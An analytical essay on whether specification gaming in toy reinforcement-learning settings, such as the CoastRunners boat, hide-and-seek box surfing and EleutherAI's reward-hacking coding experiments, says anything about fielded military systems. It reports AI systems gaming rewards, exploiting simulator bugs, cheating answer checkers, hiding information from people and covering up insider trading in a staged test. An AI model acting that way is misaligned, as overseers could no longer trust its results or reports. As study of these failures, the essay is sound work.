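# Whether specification gaming in toy reinforcement learning is evidence about the risks of fielded security systems

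## What specification gaming is, and why defence analysts cite it

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Instead of finishing the race, the program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, which scored higher than it could have by completing the course. AI researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking, when a learning system scores well on the objective its designers wrote down, but in a way they did not intend. Since at least 2018, writers on defence have cited this case and others like it as a warning about weapons, command systems and cyber defences. It is still unclear whether such results are evidence about fielded systems, meaning those that armed forces issue to operators for real missions.

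### Rewards and proxies

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learning program, or agent, acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulator, and receives a number called the reward. The training procedure adjusts the agent to make behaviour that brought high reward more likely. The rule that assigns the rewards is the reward function. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 26 surprising results from machine learning, gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it. After enough attempts, the robot has a policy, a way of choosing actions in each situation, that collects a lot of reward over the long run. The method is attractive because nobody has to tell the robot how to carry a mug, but nobody tells it why people want the mug in the sink either.

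Designers often cannot directly reward what they want. In NetHack, for example, a dungeon game from 1987, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bringing it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would have nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore usually reward the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. In a 2021 competition, as Dharna and colleagues recount, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there repeatedly. Designers also need a proxy when the aim itself is hard to measure, such as keeping a conversation suitably polite.

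Training increases the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, the sum of the rewards over an episode of T steps. The designers care about some other quantity, which appears nowhere in the program. Most of the time this does no harm, because the two rise together. For example, a system that makes few mistakes on a large set of labelled photographs will usually do well on new ones. Specification gaming occurs when training finds behaviour that raises the total reward but leaves the quantity the designers care about low.

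### Three levels of specification

Rudner and Toner (2021) give the clearest account of this gap for a policy audience in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They distinguish three levels, again using the example of a robot with a mug.

- The **ideal specification** is what the designers really want, whether or not anyone could write it down: the robot moves the mug from one place to another within a certain time, and breaks neither the mug nor anything else.
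- The **design specification** is the proxy that the designers actually build in. For the robot it might be a formula that rewards keeping a distance from other objects and subtracts points for slowness or for putting the mug in the wrong place.
- The **revealed specification** is what the system does once it is running.

In CoastRunners, the ideal specification was to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The design specification was the game's score, which goes up when a boat hits targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The revealed specification was to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. The case counts as gaming because the boat's behaviour fitted the design specification very well and the ideal specification hardly at all.

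Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI company DeepMind, define the term as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They blame the design of the task, which includes the training environment as well as the reward function, rather than the learning algorithm. For someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can find high scores, an unexpected loophole is a good sign. The boat example supports their view that the environment is part of the problem. Dharna and colleagues think the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been arranged slightly differently or the course had no lagoon, so a reviewer who read only the reward function could have missed the problem. For defence, this means that the assumptions inside a training simulator need as much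 scrutiny as the reward function.

### Failures that look similar

Specification gaming could occur in a military decision-support system, which is software that sifts intelligence and presents commanders with ranked targets or courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest in a policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*, that overseers might inadvertently reward a slightly wrong objective, so that the system learns to rank low-value targets that are easy to confirm above high-value ones. If the reward counts confirmations, the system is doing what it was rewarded for.

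A software bug is a different thing, a mistake in instructions that people wrote. In 1991 an error in the timing software of a Patriot missile battery caused it to miss an incoming Scud at Dhahran, and 28 American soldiers died. The case appears in CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Engineers can trace a fault like that through the program's explicit logic. A trained neural network offers no such trail, since its behaviour comes out of a vast number of learned numerical parameters. And with the boat there was no coding error to find, because the game kept score exactly as its makers had designed it to. (Bugs can still play a part. Some simulated robots have learned to exploit errors in their simulator's physics, in which case the bug supplies the loophole and training finds it.)

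In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right but the system learns the wrong aim, because both aims earned the same reward in training. CNAS describes an agent that learned to reach a coin in a series of obstacle courses, where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) imagine a surveillance drone that is assigned to track enemy movements but starts following aid convoys. That could happen if, say, every column of trucks in its training had been hostile. One way to tell this failure from gaming is to check whether the system still earns its reward. The circling boat kept collecting points, whereas the agent that ran past the coin failed by its designers' own measure.

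A system can also have the right aim and lose the ability to carry it out when conditions change. Colijn and Podar mention armies that change their uniforms during a war, so that software trained on the old ones no longer recognises combatants reliably. Finally, sensor deception requires an adversary, and it can work even if the system's reward function is flawless. An adversary might feed false sensor data to a decision-support system to make it misidentify a target. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, cites a case in which researchers put markings on a model turtle that led image-recognition software to take it for a rifle.

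These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A system that earns its points from easy targets needs a better reward function, not new photographs of uniforms, and a better reward function won't protect a radar from spoofing. However, the categories sometimes overlap, and the defence literature does not always keep them apart. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example of goal misgeneralisation is a system that is rewarded for following existing doctrine and then does badly against an enemy with irregular tactics. That could also be called a failure under changed conditions or a poor choice of proxy. Colijn and Podar list reward hacking and specification gaming as separate risks but define them almost identically.

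### From video games to defence papers

OpenAI's researchers called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game. They also drew the general lesson that designers often fall back on imperfect proxies, sometimes with dangerous results, but they did not mention war.

Eighteen months later CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a primer for policymakers by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, listed the boat alongside a Tetris program that paused the game so as never to lose, and a program that developed combat rules for a naval strategy game, where the top-scoring rule took credit for the others. It then gave a hypothetical national security example. A system tasked with keeping malware off a network might take a computer offline, since nothing can infect a disconnected machine. Or it might learn that people bring in most malware and lock them out, which the primer classes separately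 as a negative side effect. C4ISRNET's *4 ways AI can let humans down on the battlefield*, an article in the defence trade press, passed this on under the heading "The machine might cheat".

The primer said only that such cases raise questions about military uses. In a white paper for the defence community from about the same time, EFF cited the boat in arguing that armed forces should not deploy reinforcement learning at all until researchers make significant breakthroughs in reliability. It reasoned that a battlefield, unlike Go or a computer strategy game, has no settled rules, and that the stakes are far higher.

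Colijn and Podar made the argument in a paper addressed to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where the draft text relied on rigorous testing and human control to keep such weapons predictable. Citing Rudner and Toner, they replied that a system may find loopholes that testers did not foresee, and they concluded that nobody can reliably control autonomous weapons. They illustrated each danger with a short invented scenario. These scenarios explain the dangers but cannot show how likely they are, and the conclusion is much stronger than the evidence for it.

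By March 2026 the subject had shifted from game-playing agents to large language models. CNAS argued that the older cases might still be relevant because, since late 2024, a growing share of progress in the leading models has come from reinforcement learning. This method rewards a model for completing tasks and so reinforces any behaviour that earns the reward, including exploiting loopholes. CNAS also argued that a system with the wrong objective poses a different problem from an unreliable one. Greater capability should help an unreliable targeting system, but if a system has learned to pursue the wrong targets, it may only get better at finding them. Such a system can also pass its tests if the wrong objective happens to produce the right behaviour under test conditions.

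The timing of that paper reflects a Pentagon strategy published in January 2026, which held, in a line that CNAS quotes, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the strategy required the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release, and that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through the targeting platform Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. They worry that the department lacks the means to evaluate systems before fielding them, but they do not say that Claude gamed anything.

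The specification gaming documented in this literature comes from research settings or civilian software, and the examples of weapons or command systems gaming their objectives are hypothetical. CNAS cites real military accidents, the Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003, as examples of unreliable conventional systems, not of specification gaming. Extending the boat example to military systems is therefore an inference that needs its own argument.

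### The doubts

Some of the best reasons for doubting the inference come from people who take specification gaming seriously.

One doubt is that the settings are toys. Texas National Security Review's *Policy Roundtable Artificial Intelligence and International Security* argues that AI's victories at Go or on a quiz show hold only in the carefully controlled environment of the game. By the same reasoning, failures in games should not count for much outside them either. Krakovna and colleagues consider a narrower objection, that agents which exploit simulator bugs are irrelevant to a real world without simulator bugs. They answer that the bug is incidental, because the agent is exploiting a false assumption in the designers' picture of the task, and designers make false assumptions about the real world too. A system for routing traffic, for instance, might rest on the unspoken assumption that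 the road network's own software has no security holes. EFF in effect argues the reverse of the original doubt, that an environment more open than a game ought to leave more room for surprises. Both replies have some force, but they show only that gaming could carry over, not how often it does.

Another objection is that gaming is easy to spot. Anyone who watched the boat for a minute would have known that something was wrong. Rudner and Toner agree that simple cases usually become obvious well before deployment, and they see these as a matter for engineers more than for senior officials. They are concerned about subtler errors that show up only over a long period or at large scale. Their examples of these are civilian: video recommendations that favour extremist material because it holds viewers' attention, and a hiring tool at Amazon that marked down women's résumés.

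Another objection is that engineers simply fix these failures. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling. Rudner and Toner are less confident about fixes in general. The methods they reviewed in 2021 were hard or costly to apply widely, and none was guaranteed to work. They also thought major harm was unlikely as long as machine learning was limited to narrow, well-defined jobs, but a model that helps choose a thousand targets in a day is not doing that kind of job.

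The two camps contradict each other less than they seem to. The boat can be an example of a general problem and also a failure that any engineer would have caught and fixed in an afternoon. Testing might make gaming rare in the field even if it is common in training. But testing might also remove only the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, and then the fact that the boat's failure was easy to spot would be little reassurance about fielded systems.

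The question therefore has to be split into smaller ones before anyone can answer it. Does gaming follow from optimisation in general, or from careless scoring in a few games? Do armed forces field systems trained hard against a proxy, or mostly systems built in other ways? Would a tester notice the behaviour, and could an engineer then remove it without opening another loophole? If it did reach the field, what harm would it do? A sceptic can accept that gaming follows from optimisation in general but deny that armed forces field systems trained in this way. The answers may also differ for a missile interceptor, a network defence tool and a language model that drafts target lists.

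## What happened in the best-known cases

### CoastRunners

The circling boat turned up during routine benchmarking. In late 2016 OpenAI had just begun to use Universe, its software for training and measuring agents, and its researchers wanted to compare learning algorithms on racing games. They included CoastRunners because they assumed that a boat's score would reflect how well it raced. The game's makers, not OpenAI, had written the scoring rule, and they wrote it for people, who already know they are supposed to finish the race.

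In the lagoon, the agent timed each circle to hit all three targets just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way round the track, yet OpenAI reported that it scored 20 percent higher on average than human players. The post doesn't give the number of training runs or describe the human players, who may have been trying to win the race rather than score points, so the figure is a poor measure of how well the agent handled a boat. Still, anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought the agent was a very good racer.

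Simple arithmetic explains why looping outscored racing. Suppose every target is worth p points and reappears after t seconds. A boat that circles through three targets every t seconds earns 3p per circle for as long as the game lasts. A racing boat earns p for each target it passes and nothing in between, so circling is better whenever the boat would pass fewer than three targets in t seconds of racing. (OpenAI published no values for p or t.) The comparison depends on where the targets are, which is why Dharna and colleagues partly blame the layout. They note that rewarding a player for items along a path is a reasonable way to teach it to follow the path, but if the items reappear, the same rule rewards staying in place.

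Later accounts differ slightly from OpenAI's. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. In OpenAI's account, the points were part of the game and the researchers used them as they were. Adopting an existing score is a different mistake from writing a bad reward function, and probably an easier one to make. An organisation that bought a simulator with its own scoring system could do the same.

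In the post, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei drew fairly restrained conclusions from the case. They wrote that imperfect proxies often work well, but that failures like this one are a problem because engineers expect systems to be reliable and predictable. They suggested several remedies. An agent could learn by imitating people, most of whom would head for the finish, so nobody would need to write a reward function. People could also judge the agent's attempts or share the controls with it. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that racing games are usually about finishing.

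Clark and Amodei saw problems with the last idea in particular. An agent that had learned from games that driving off the road does little harm might apply that lesson where it does great harm. And if a neural network inferred the reward, it might assign high reward to behaviour that served no sensible goal. They did not report trying any of these remedies on the boat.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) tested whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools. They built a hide-and-seek environment in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and randomly arranged walls. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

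Each game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and neither team received any reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. On each later step, the hiders received a reward of 1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Hiders who stayed out of sight for all the remaining steps scored 144. Neither team received a reward for touching a box or a ramp.

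The agents learned by playing against each other over hundreds of millions of games. The standard version took 34 hours and 31.7 billion simulated steps to reach the fourth of six stages of play. According to OpenAI's post on the experiment, agents trained with a quarter of the usual amount of experience per update never reached that stage in the games allotted to them.

The first exploit appeared before any of this worked, in early versions where the floor had no edge. Dharna and colleagues recount that the hiders used their head start to grab a piece of wall, then ran backwards for ever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. This satisfied the reward function perfectly, and in their account the hiders always won this way. Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarised OpenAI's post at the time, reported that the hiders ran off with a box, and only in rare cases. The two accounts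 may describe different versions of the playground.

To stop this behaviour, Baker and colleagues put walls around the play area and gave a reward of −10 to any agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square, a penalty ten times as large as the reward for a step in hiding. When they removed the walls and put one hider against one seeker, the hider returned to a version of the old behaviour, running away behind boxes instead of building anything. With teams of up to three and still no walls, play went on to the fourth stage.

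In the full playground, the games developed much as the researchers had hoped. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together into shelters and locking them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to drag a ramp up to the shelter and climb in. After another 10 million, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before the seekers could move. The researchers expected no new strategies after this.

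After 380 million games of simulated hide-and-seek, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box to the hiders' shelter. Baker and colleagues call this box surfing. It worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator did not check whether they were standing on the ground. An agent that stood on a box and held on to it could therefore move the box along with itself, which a person on a real crate could not do.

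The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. They also found a flaw in the simulation that let them push a ramp through the wall at a corner of the play area, if they held it at a certain angle, so that the seekers could no longer reach it. The seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at an angle that launched them upwards.

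Sorting these behaviours into intended and unintended takes some care. Baker and colleagues present box surfing as the fifth of the six strategies in their main result, but their closing discussion also lists it among the small inaccuracies that the agents had exploited and that better environments would not contain. The chasing, the shelters, the climbing and the locking away of ramps would make sense in a real yard, while box surfing and pushing ramps through walls depend on inaccurate physics. Locking up all the boxes is harder to classify. It is a legitimate move, but the hiders had to learn it only because the seekers had found a bug.

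Surprising behavior is not always specification gaming. In a side experiment, Baker and colleagues scattered 50 food pellets in the middle of the room and rewarded the seekers for collecting them, while the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with long boxes. The researchers wrote that this completely surprised them, but it kept the food safe, which was the task they had set.

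They had also added a small penalty for hiders who went too near the walls, to keep them close to the food. When the penalty applied for the whole game, the hiders still forced the seekers into the corner, but they did it from the middle by pushing them with a long box. Learning this took about four times as much training as learning to trap the seekers with no penalty.

### A flawed score or a flawed environment

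Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two families. In the first, the agent follows the rules of its environment, but the rules for awarding points do not match what the designers want, as with the boat. In the second, the score may be reasonable, but the environment has a bug or lacks a constraint, and the agent uses the gap to avoid the challenge. Box surfing is in the second family because the seekers were supposed to get a clear view of the hiders. Designers usually fix the first kind by changing what they reward and the second by repairing the simulator.

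A system that exploits a flawed score can keep looking successful outside the simulator if it is still judged by that score, but one that exploits false physics will fail even by its own score, because the exploit doesn't work under real physics. Dharna and colleagues include an example from the shooting game Doom. Two researchers, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the game, and the agent found ways of moving that kept the imitation monsters from ever firing. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that such a strategy looks good inside the imitation but fails in the actual game.

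However, many cases are hard to classify. The hiders who ran away forever exploited both a missing boundary, which is a fault in the environment, and a reward function that did not penalize leaving. The researchers changed both. Dharna and colleagues filed the case under flawed environments but acknowledged that it could easily have gone under flawed scores. They say much the same of a case from the strategy game StarCraft, which would have gone in a different category if its designers had fixed it with a penalty.

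The boat case also had two possible fixes. OpenAI could have changed the score by awarding points for progress around the course, or changed the environment by stopping the targets from reappearing. Either would probably have ended the circling. Whether a failure is labelled a scoring problem or an environment problem therefore often depends more on which repair somebody chose, or thought of first, than on the agent's behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the reward function and the training environment as parts of a single task specification, though they also discuss simulator bugs as a separate class.

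### How researchers compiled the catalogues

Most people who cite these cases found them in one of three collections. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public list in 2018 by merging several existing ones, and she invited others to send in more examples. By April 2020 it held around 60. She included only behaviour that was clearly a hack and not just a poor solution, which keeps out ambiguous cases but also favours the most striking ones.

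*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from a neighbouring field. Digital evolution improves a design by making many slightly altered copies, scoring each with a "fitness function", and breeding from the best. The fitness function serves the same purpose as a reward function in reinforcement learning and fails in similar ways. In one well-known experiment, a researcher who wanted creatures that walked fast selected for horizontal speed and got tall, rigid creatures that fell over.

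The organisers appealed for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 as a collection of "greatest hits". Everyone behind a chosen story became a co-author. The organisers collected the stories because such results were seldom published. Researchers regarded them as nuisances, fixed the bug, reran the experiment and told the story at conferences. The organisers sorted the stories into four groups. Two of these, badly specified fitness functions and the accidental discovery of bugs, correspond closely to the families of flawed scores and flawed environments. The other two cover results that were better than anyone had expected and results that resembled something in nature.

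In August 2026, Dharna and colleagues published a sequel that covers all of machine learning. They advertised on social media and through their own networks for stories of AI surprising its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also wrote directly to researchers who they thought had a good story, sometimes because they had heard it over drinks at a conference. Of the 26 anecdotes, 16 are new, mostly told in the words of the people who ran the experiments. The other ten come from the public record. They include CoastRunners and hide-and-seek, so the sequel adds little new evidence that those two cases happened as described. Only 12 of the 26 are listed under reward hacking, and several of the rest are successes, such as a celebrated move in the board game Go.

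The collection mostly excludes staged demonstrations, in which researchers build a test to see whether a model will deceive or manipulate someone. In one such experiment, a language model in the role of a stock trader at a simulated firm engaged in insider trading and tried to cover it up. The collection was meant to gather behaviour that had turned up while people were working on something else. This makes it better evidence that gaming arises without anyone looking for it, but it provides little evidence about how models behave when a tester sets out to tempt them.

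The three collections are less independent than they look. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both published catalogues, Krakovna is a co-author of the later one, and the same famous cases recur. None of the compilers counted the training runs without gaming, so the collections show that gaming occurs in many kinds of system but not how often.

### What the cases share and what they lack

In both famous cases, the researchers used a measure that seemed sensible, and the agents scored well on it. People found the problem by watching what the agents did, with little help from the measure. Baker and colleagues point out that reward is a poor guide to progress in a competitive game, because flat reward may mean that both sides are improving equally or that both have stopped learning. They instead measured how far boxes moved and counted how many the agents locked, and they expected suitable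 measures to become harder to devise as environments grew.

Neither case involved real stakes. CoastRunners appears as *Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms from AI. The entry lists OpenAI as both the developer of the system and the party it harmed. An automatic label on the entry wrongly places the event after deployment, although the agent was only ever an experiment.

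Of the cases Dharna and colleagues collected, an experiment on a fusion reactor in Switzerland came closest to having real stakes. A learned controller held the plasma steady by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists were impressed but asked the researchers not to do it again. The researchers then removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it.

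The cases also lack an adversary from outside the game. The hiders' opponents were good at finding weaknesses, but in the standard set-up both teams ran on the same neural network, had the same few actions and pursued exactly opposite rewards. Nobody studied the finished hiders to exploit their habits, fed them false sensor readings or introduced equipment that the simulator did not contain. A real opponent might do any of these things, and might also deliberately provoke a behaviour left over from training.

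No one outside the research teams had to accept these agents for use. An acceptance test would have needed a requirement written separately from the reward function. OpenAI's benchmark had none. It used the game's score both to train the boat and to grade it, and by that measure the boat outperformed the human players. A buyer who wanted a racing boat would presumably also have checked whether it finished the race, which it did not.

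## What a toy example can be evidence of

The circling boat is good evidence for some claims and almost no evidence for others, so anyone who cites it should say which claim they want it to support. A single well-documented case can show that something is possible. To learn how it happens, researchers have to change the conditions and see whether the behaviour changes. To learn how often it happens, they also have to count the occasions when it didn't.

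### Possibility, mechanism and frequency

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw similar distinctions for research on deception and other human-like failures in language models. Behavioural evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate under stated conditions. Functional evidence shows that, in a setting like real use, the behaviour reliably has some effect that matters for safety. Causal evidence explains why the behaviour occurs and requires experiments that test other explanations. A study can identify a cause without showing any harm. Gupta and colleagues complain that researchers often demonstrate a behaviour and then write as if they had found the motive.

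The toy cases provide fairly good evidence about what causes an exploit. In hide-and-seek, for example, removing the walls brought back the running-away exploit when one hider faced one seeker, but not with teams of up to three. The layout and team size therefore both affected whether the exploit appeared.

Similar exploits turn up under different training methods. The simulated creatures that fell over instead of walking came from digital evolution in the 1990s, and reinforcement learning later produced closely related tricks. Dharna and colleagues mention a six-legged robot that an evolutionary search taught to walk upside down without using its feet, and a humanoid that learned to move forward on its hips. They infer that gaming is not specific to any one algorithm. That seems right, since these methods have little in common except that they favour whatever scores well. But all four cases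 involve moving a body, which makes them weaker evidence about, say, radar software.

Lehman and colleagues wrote that their stories highlight how common such surprises are in practice, and Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour commonplace in modern AI. But neither group counted the runs without gaming. Suppose researchers had carried out 100,000 training runs. If one run in ten involved gaming, there would be 10,000 cases to choose from, and if one in a thousand did, there would be 100. Either rate would provide enough cases for a collection of 26 or 32 stories, so readers could not tell from the collection how common gaming was.

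### What the catalogues leave out

People are more likely to write down a striking case than a dull one. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises research on AI "scheming" on these grounds and compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers recorded feats like this but did not work out how often an apt combination would come up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs.

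The boat is better evidence than "water bird" in one respect, because nobody doubts that it circled. Like "water bird", though, it doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs. Summerfield and colleagues propose that anyone who reports an example should also report how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances.

Uneventful training runs tend not to be published, because they make poor anecdotes. One exception is *Investigating reward hacking*, by the AI research group EleutherAI. The researchers assembled about 750 coding problems, with 26 kinds of loophole in the programs that checked the answers, and used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen 3 family on them. They tried many variations, but the models learned to use the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for some.

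The researchers then trained several models directly on examples of exploits and tested them on kinds of exploits that the examples did not include. Without being asked to cheat, GPT-OSS 20B cheated in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5 percent. EleutherAI decided to continue with the GPT-OSS family because its top priority was to produce hacking that it could study. That choice makes sense for testing remedies, but it means that EleutherAI's later results will come from models chosen because they hack readily.

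Even with a full count of runs, researchers would still have to decide which behavior to count. Some of the apparent hacks in EleutherAI's runs were genuine but faulty attempts at the task that a weak checker had passed. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same sets of language-model answers under different grading rules, and the share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

Another selection effect is that people can record only the exploits they have found. Dharna and colleagues describe an image program, CycleGAN, that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and then turn the maps back into photographs. A map has room for much less visible detail than a photograph, so the program encoded the missing detail in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see. For example, black dots on a white roof reappeared in the final photograph even though that part of the map looked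 plain grey. Anyone who looked only at the maps would have found nothing wrong.

Catalogues of specification gaming leave out runs in which nothing went wrong, which makes gaming look more common than it is. They also leave out exploits that nobody noticed, which makes it look rarer. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. Because the catalogues include only exploits that somebody caught, they also can't be used to judge tests by estimating how many exploits get past inspection.

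### How far one case should shift opinion

Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Write H for a hypothesis, E for an observation, and P(E | H) for the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. Then:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The odds on a hypothesis after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The observation supports the hypothesis only if this ratio is above 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the observation should change nobody's mind, however vivid it is. Reiss (2018), in *Against external validity*, objects that Bayesians conflate the relevance of a piece of evidence with the strength of the whole case for a hypothesis. The likelihood ratio concerns only relevance, and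 the starting odds must come from elsewhere.

OpenAI's report about the boat can be evidence for the general hypothesis that ordinary training sometimes produces agents that exploit gaps nobody pointed out to them. If the hypothesis is true, someone was almost bound to report a case like this eventually, whereas if it is false, the report needs another explanation, such as a coding error. With invented probabilities of 0.9 for such a report if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false, the likelihood ratio is 18. A reader who began at even odds should end up at 18 to 1, or about 95 percent.

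The boat bears on whether a particular air-defence system carries an exploit only through the general hypothesis, because it would have circled in 2016 whether or not that system has one. Suppose the reader thinks the system has a 2 percent chance of carrying an exploit if the general hypothesis is true, and no chance if it is false. The reader's estimate should then be 1 percent before hearing about the boat and about 1.9 percent afterwards. More examples like the boat cannot raise it above 2 percent. Only evidence about the air-defence system itself, such as how its developers trained it or how it behaved in tests, could do that.

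### Five conditions for harm

Gaming does harm in the field only if five conditions hold. The table gives each condition an invented probability, assuming the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Developers optimise the system against a measure | 0.5 |
| The measure or the training environment has a gap | 0.9 |
| Training finds the gap | 0.4 |
| The exploit survives detection, repair and testing | 0.05 |
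| The system uses the exploit on a real mission, with serious consequences | 0.2 |

The probability that all five hold is the product:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0018

The result, 0.0018, is a little under 1 in 500. It is not an estimate for any real system, but the arithmetic shows which disagreements matter. If training were twice as likely to find the gap (0.8 instead of 0.4), the result would double to 0.0036. If testing missed half of all exploits instead of one in twenty, the result would be ten times as large, 0.018. Proof that every measure has a gap would raise the result only from 0.0018 to 0.002. On these numbers, disagreement about the quality of testing matters far more than disagreement about whether proxies are ever perfect.

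The boat met the first three conditions but not the fourth, because people watched it and saw what it was doing. It is therefore evidence mainly about whether measures have gaps and whether training finds them. Neither the boat nor the catalogues can show how often a military test would miss an exploit, or what an exploit would do on a real mission.

The factors in this multiplication may depend on each other. Harder training might find more gaps and also produce exploits that are harder to spot, in which case improving the training method would raise two factors at once. Errors in the factors also multiply. If each of the last three probabilities could be half or double its estimate, the product could be anywhere from about 0.0002 to 0.014.

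A small probability of failure in each system can also add up across many systems. If an armed force fielded 100 different systems, each with an independent 0.0018 chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 16 percent. This is part of the case for acting early. Gupta and colleagues discuss the objection that demanding strong evidence is unwise when missing a real danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, and that the makers of tobacco and fossil fuels benefited from such demands for decades. They answer that behavioural evidence alone can justify monitoring and outside evaluation, but that nobody should describe uncertain evidence as if it were settled. By that standard, the boat example seems to justify looking for gaming in a weapon's test programme, but not announcing that the weapon has the problem.

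### From the model to the target

Toxicologists who feed a chemical to rats usually want to know what it does to people. Philosophers of science call it extrapolation when researchers experiment on a model to draw conclusions about a target they can't experiment on. A result has external validity if it also holds outside the experiment that produced it.

The simplest policy is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a compelling reason to doubt it. As Reiss points out, this works for parachutes, whose benefit is so large that differences between people hardly matter. It works badly for poisons, because species vary so much in how they digest things. Anyone who draws conclusions about a weapon directly from the boat example is assuming that gaming is like the parachute case, and that the differences between the two systems hardly matter.

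A more careful researcher would first check that the model and the target work in the same way, but this leads to what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott asks what entitles researchers to extrapolate if they have not tested the effect in the target, and why they need the model if they have. An analyst who knew a missile system well enough to be sure that it games its objective as the boat did would not need the boat as evidence.

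Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps of the process in the model, then compare only those steps where the target is most likely to differ. For example, aflatoxins, poisons made by mould, cause cancer in rats but not in mice, so it was unclear which animal was the better guide to people. The early steps of metabolism were similar in all three species. At a later step, mice broke down the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Researchers could therefore identify the rat as the better model without giving people aflatoxin in a trial.

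An analyst could do something similar with gaming, using the three levels at which Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, says a model and a target can differ. The values of the variables may differ, for example if a defence contractor trains its software for far fewer steps than a games laboratory would. The strength of a relationship may differ, for example if extra training uncovers exploits quickly in one simulator and slowly in another. Or the causal structure may differ. If engineers wrote a missile interceptor's rules by hand and never tuned them against a score, reward has no effect on its behaviour, and the boat example is irrelevant to it. Analysts can often check the causal structure from design documents, even if they have never caught the system gaming anything.

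Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, doubt that Steel escapes the circle, because they think the human data used in the aflatoxin comparison made the rat data unnecessary. This objection seems too strong, since some of the human data came, as they note, from blood samples in a laboratory, which could not have shown on their own that aflatoxin causes cancer in people.

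Their other objection, that people often misunderstand mechanisms, is more worrying. Doctors once gave heart-attack patients certain drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, because they believed those heartbeats could lead to sudden death. Each step of the reasoning looked sound. But in a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5 percent of those who took either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2 percent of those who took a placebo. The drugs had set off some other process that nobody suspected. The argument from the boat to a weapon is also a chain of plausible steps. A fielded system contains much that the boat's game did not, including operators and safety interlocks, and any of these might block an exploit or make it worse.

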